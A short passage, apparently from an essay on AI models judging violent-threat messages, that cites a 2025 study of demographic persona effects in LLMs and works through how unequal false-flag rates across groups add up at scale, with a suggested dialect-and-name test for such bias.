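Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. In *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025), models answered questions about conflicts while playing people from different demographic groups. Their answers varied considerably with the assigned identity, sometimes in ways that contradicted research on crime. These results don't show that a model would judge a real user's threat unfairly.

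Even a small bias would matter at scale. If 50,000 harmless people in each of two groups mentioned violent thoughts, a model that flagged 1% of one group and 2% of the other would wrongly flag 500 people in the first and 1,000 in the second. Testers could check for such bias by sending the boy's five messages in different dialects and with different names for him and his classmates, then comparing how often the model asked a question, refused or called for human review.
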